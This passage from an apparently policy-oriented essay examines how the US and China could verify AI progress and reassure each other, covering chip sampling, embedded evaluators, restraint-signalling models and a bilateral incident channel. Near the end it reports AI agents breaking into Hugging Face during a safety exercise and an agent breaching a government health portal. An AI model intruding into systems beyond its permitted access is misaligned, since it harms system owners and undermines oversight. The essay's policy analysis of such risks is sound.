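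Inspectors would also have to catch chips that someone had tampered with at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If n chips are compromised and testers always recognise a bad one, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.999^n.

| Compromised chips | Chance that testers find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
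| 5,000 | Over 99% |

Sampling would therefore be good at stopping a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but almost useless against someone who needs only one compromised chip, which may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. A state could also build chips without the processor or stockpile old ones, so Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations. Nobody has deployed such a system, and its designers have said the technology might take several years to develop.

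### Letting outsiders into the laboratory

Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could learn things that chip counts don't show, because they could test unreleased models, notice a new method and follow progress from month to month. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for "embedded" evaluators from independent organisations and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals slow down more readily when they can see each other's unreleased work, which suggests that such pledges could help.

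But the pledges come from two American companies, and the Chinese government learns nothing from the pledges alone. Beijing would need to see the evaluators' findings and have some reason to believe them. It might reasonably suspect that Washington would stop an American evaluator from reporting a breakthrough with military uses. Beijing would find a Chinese evaluator more convincing, but no American laboratory is likely to give one access to its best model.

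As a compromise, evaluators could publish only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a model can carry out AI research without human help. Those answers would reveal much less than the tests behind them. The answers would still be uncertain, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies can also disclose their internal models, as OpenAI partly did with its mathematics manuscripts, but a rival sees only what the companies choose to show.

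| Measure | Capability | Progress | Intentions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of chips and data centres | Upper limit on compute | Growth of compute | Very little | Outside estimates, but no US–China register |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether chips have kept to agreed limits | Whether a large training run has taken place | Some, if a state accepts limits that bind it | Proposal |
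| Embedded evaluators | Tests of unreleased models | Good, if access is continuous | Some knowledge of a company's plans | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Disclosure of internal models | A minimum | Occasional glimpses | Very little | Voluntary and partial |
| Incident channel | Only what an accident exposes | Very little | Whether an intrusion was deliberate, if the rival believes the explanation | Agreed, with the details unsettled |

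Governments and companies can accept the last two measures most easily because they control what they say, but a suspicious rival will find those measures the least convincing for the same reason. None of the five measures would reveal much about what a government would do with a decisive lead.

### Can a leader prove that it will not exploit its lead?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, could persuade other countries that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible. A rival that was persuaded would have less reason to start a preventive war, even if it could not tell how far ahead the United States was.

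In the model, State A leads State B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a costly signal that it is restrained, and B then decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 40, and that an aggressive A would gain 100 by exploiting its lead while a restrained A would gain nothing. B would lose 100 if A did so. If A leaves its lead unused, both get zero.

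A might first try to reassure B with a sunk cost, such as money it cannot recover. A restrained state would pay up to 40 to avoid a war. But an aggressive state would pay up to 140, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 later. An aggressive A will therefore copy any signal that a restrained A would pay for, and B learns nothing. Instalment costs, which A has to keep paying whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

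The other approach is to penalize breaking the promise. Political scientists call this tying hands, and the usual example is a public commitment that would embarrass a leader who abandoned it. A penalty of 30 would cut an aggressive A's gain from exploiting its lead from 100 to 70, so A would still exploit it. A penalty of more than 100 would make A hold back. B still couldn't tell which kind of state it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because either kind would keep the promise.

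Telling the two kinds apart is harder still. In the model, B can do so only if the aggressive state also strongly dislikes leaving its lead unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. With these numbers, that dislike would have to be worth at least 40 and the penalty at least 140. The aggressive state would then refuse to make the promise and B would attack it, but the promise would prevent a war with the other kind of state.

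Patell and Guest think ordinary reputational penalties are probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country with a decisive advantage would need its reputation abroad less. They call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that seems large now may be trivial to a much more powerful state. There is also a type shift problem, since the next government might be more aggressive, or the present one might become so once domination was within reach.

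They suggest a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This is a reducible cost, which a state bears at first and recovers by behaving well. But the chips might be worth little compared with the gains from domination, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

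More drastic "foreclosure guarantees" would make exploitation impossible. The United States might build AI systems that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. But developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. Even an AI that did refuse might help invent a technology that people could use as a weapon, or help build a successor that lacked the rule. B would also have to be sure that no secret model or weapon existed outside the system, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

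Congress could offer a more familiar kind of reassurance by requiring presidents to consult it before using force, but whether the requirement covered an AI-enabled first strike would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Patell and Guest also point out that new rules for secret weapons programmes could alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

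The prospects improve when B is unsure that it is in danger. In the example, B attacks if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and exploit it. Suppose B sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that A will get it if it is possible, and a 90 per cent chance that A will exploit it if A gets it. The overall chance is 43 per cent, so B attacks. If A's assurances reduce the chance B gives to exploitation from 90 to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls to 38 per cent and B waits.

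This makes modest measures useful, because a penalty too small to restrain the most aggressive government may still restrain one that has less to gain. But B may not be near the threshold. If B were already certain that a decisive American lead was coming, the same assurances would leave it with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

### Would sharing the technology help?

A leader could offer its rival some of the benefits of its lead instead of promising not to exploit it. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager find in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that such a bargain can work without perfect monitoring. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects their facilities to check that they are not building weapons.

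A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a state that is behind receives benefits worth S for giving up its own dangerous project. If it secretly continues, it gains another 20 when nobody notices and loses the shared benefits when the leader catches it. It will keep the bargain if the chance of detection is at least

20 ÷ (S + 20).

The leader has to catch two out of three cheats if S is 10, but only two out of five if S is 30. Sharing more can therefore make up for poor monitoring, which is useful when better monitoring would expose too many secrets.

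The shared technology may, however, help a state that cheats. If the shared knowledge raised the gain from a secret project from 20 to 60, the required chance of detection with S at 30 would go back up to two in three. A leader could reduce this danger by giving its rival access to finished models or their products while keeping the methods to itself. But the leader could easily withdraw that access, and the weaker state might fear losing it once its own research had fallen hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues' work also suggests that in a highly decisive race, rivals take more risks with safety when they know they are closely matched.

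Washington is moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

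### Needing to know less about the rival

Researchers at RAND have looked for policies that would work even if each side knew little about the other's AI. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines mutual restraint with resilience. The United States and China would each avoid steps that looked like a bid for dominance, and each would make its own AI industry and society harder to cripple. If both could withstand a cyberattack or a sudden disadvantage, a mistaken estimate of the other's progress would be less dangerous.

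The restraint half of this has the weakness Patell and Guest describe, because an aggressive state can also promise restraint while it catches up or pulls ahead. The resilience half does not depend on trust, but it can reduce transparency, because a rival can't count the hidden AI facilities that Mazarr favours. Hardening known sites would protect them with less loss of transparency.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy focuses on the moment when a rival reaches AGI first. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. A state following the strategy would similarly prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough, so that fear would not drive it to attack or rush out an unsafe system of its own.

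In the earlier attack formula, the strategy lowers W, the expected loss from waiting, so the state would need a better chance of success before an attack made sense. This holds even if the state learns nothing new about its rival, which makes the strategy attractive when intelligence is poor.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what a state would have to survive. It can keep spare power supplies and offline backups, and protect its nuclear forces, but it cannot test these defences against weapons that a future AI might invent. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, the defences would fail. Fearon's argument that a few surviving nuclear weapons can still deter gives some reason to think they would hold. Defences may also come too late, because they may take years to build and a government may not pay for them until the danger is obvious.

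Resilience can frighten a rival too. A country that could survive retaliation might be more willing to attack, which is why Cold War strategists worried about missile defence. Each state can also make only itself resilient, not its rival. If China believed it could not survive an American breakthrough, better American defences would make it less likely to attack only by lowering the attack's chance of success. Resilience would be most stabilising if both sides pursued it.

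### The US–China talks

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first dialogue on AI risks, held in the United States in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

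Two incidents support the case for an AI incident channel between the United States and China. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if something similar happened between the two countries, it was unclear how either could assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

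A telephone call alone would not achieve this, because an attacker would also say the intrusion was an accident. Suppose China thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would claim an accident after 95 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of attacks, the claim would lower China's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 46 per cent. If Washington also sent technical records that it could fake in only one attack in ten, the estimate would fall to about 10 per cent. But those records might show how the AI system worked or how its developers monitored it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

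The governments also have to decide what to report. Triolo expects each to need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and then the two to need an agreed threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested focusing on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to take up similar questions and wanted rules on how quickly to report, what to share and what would happen to a side that failed to comply.

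Bessent set out broader aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could improve safety while revealing fairly little, since a country can explain how it tests models without sharing the results. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the two sides then discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

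Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military operations without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account that mentions only keeping AI under human control in general. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

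Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence and helping each government understand the risks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. According to UDN, the two governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.
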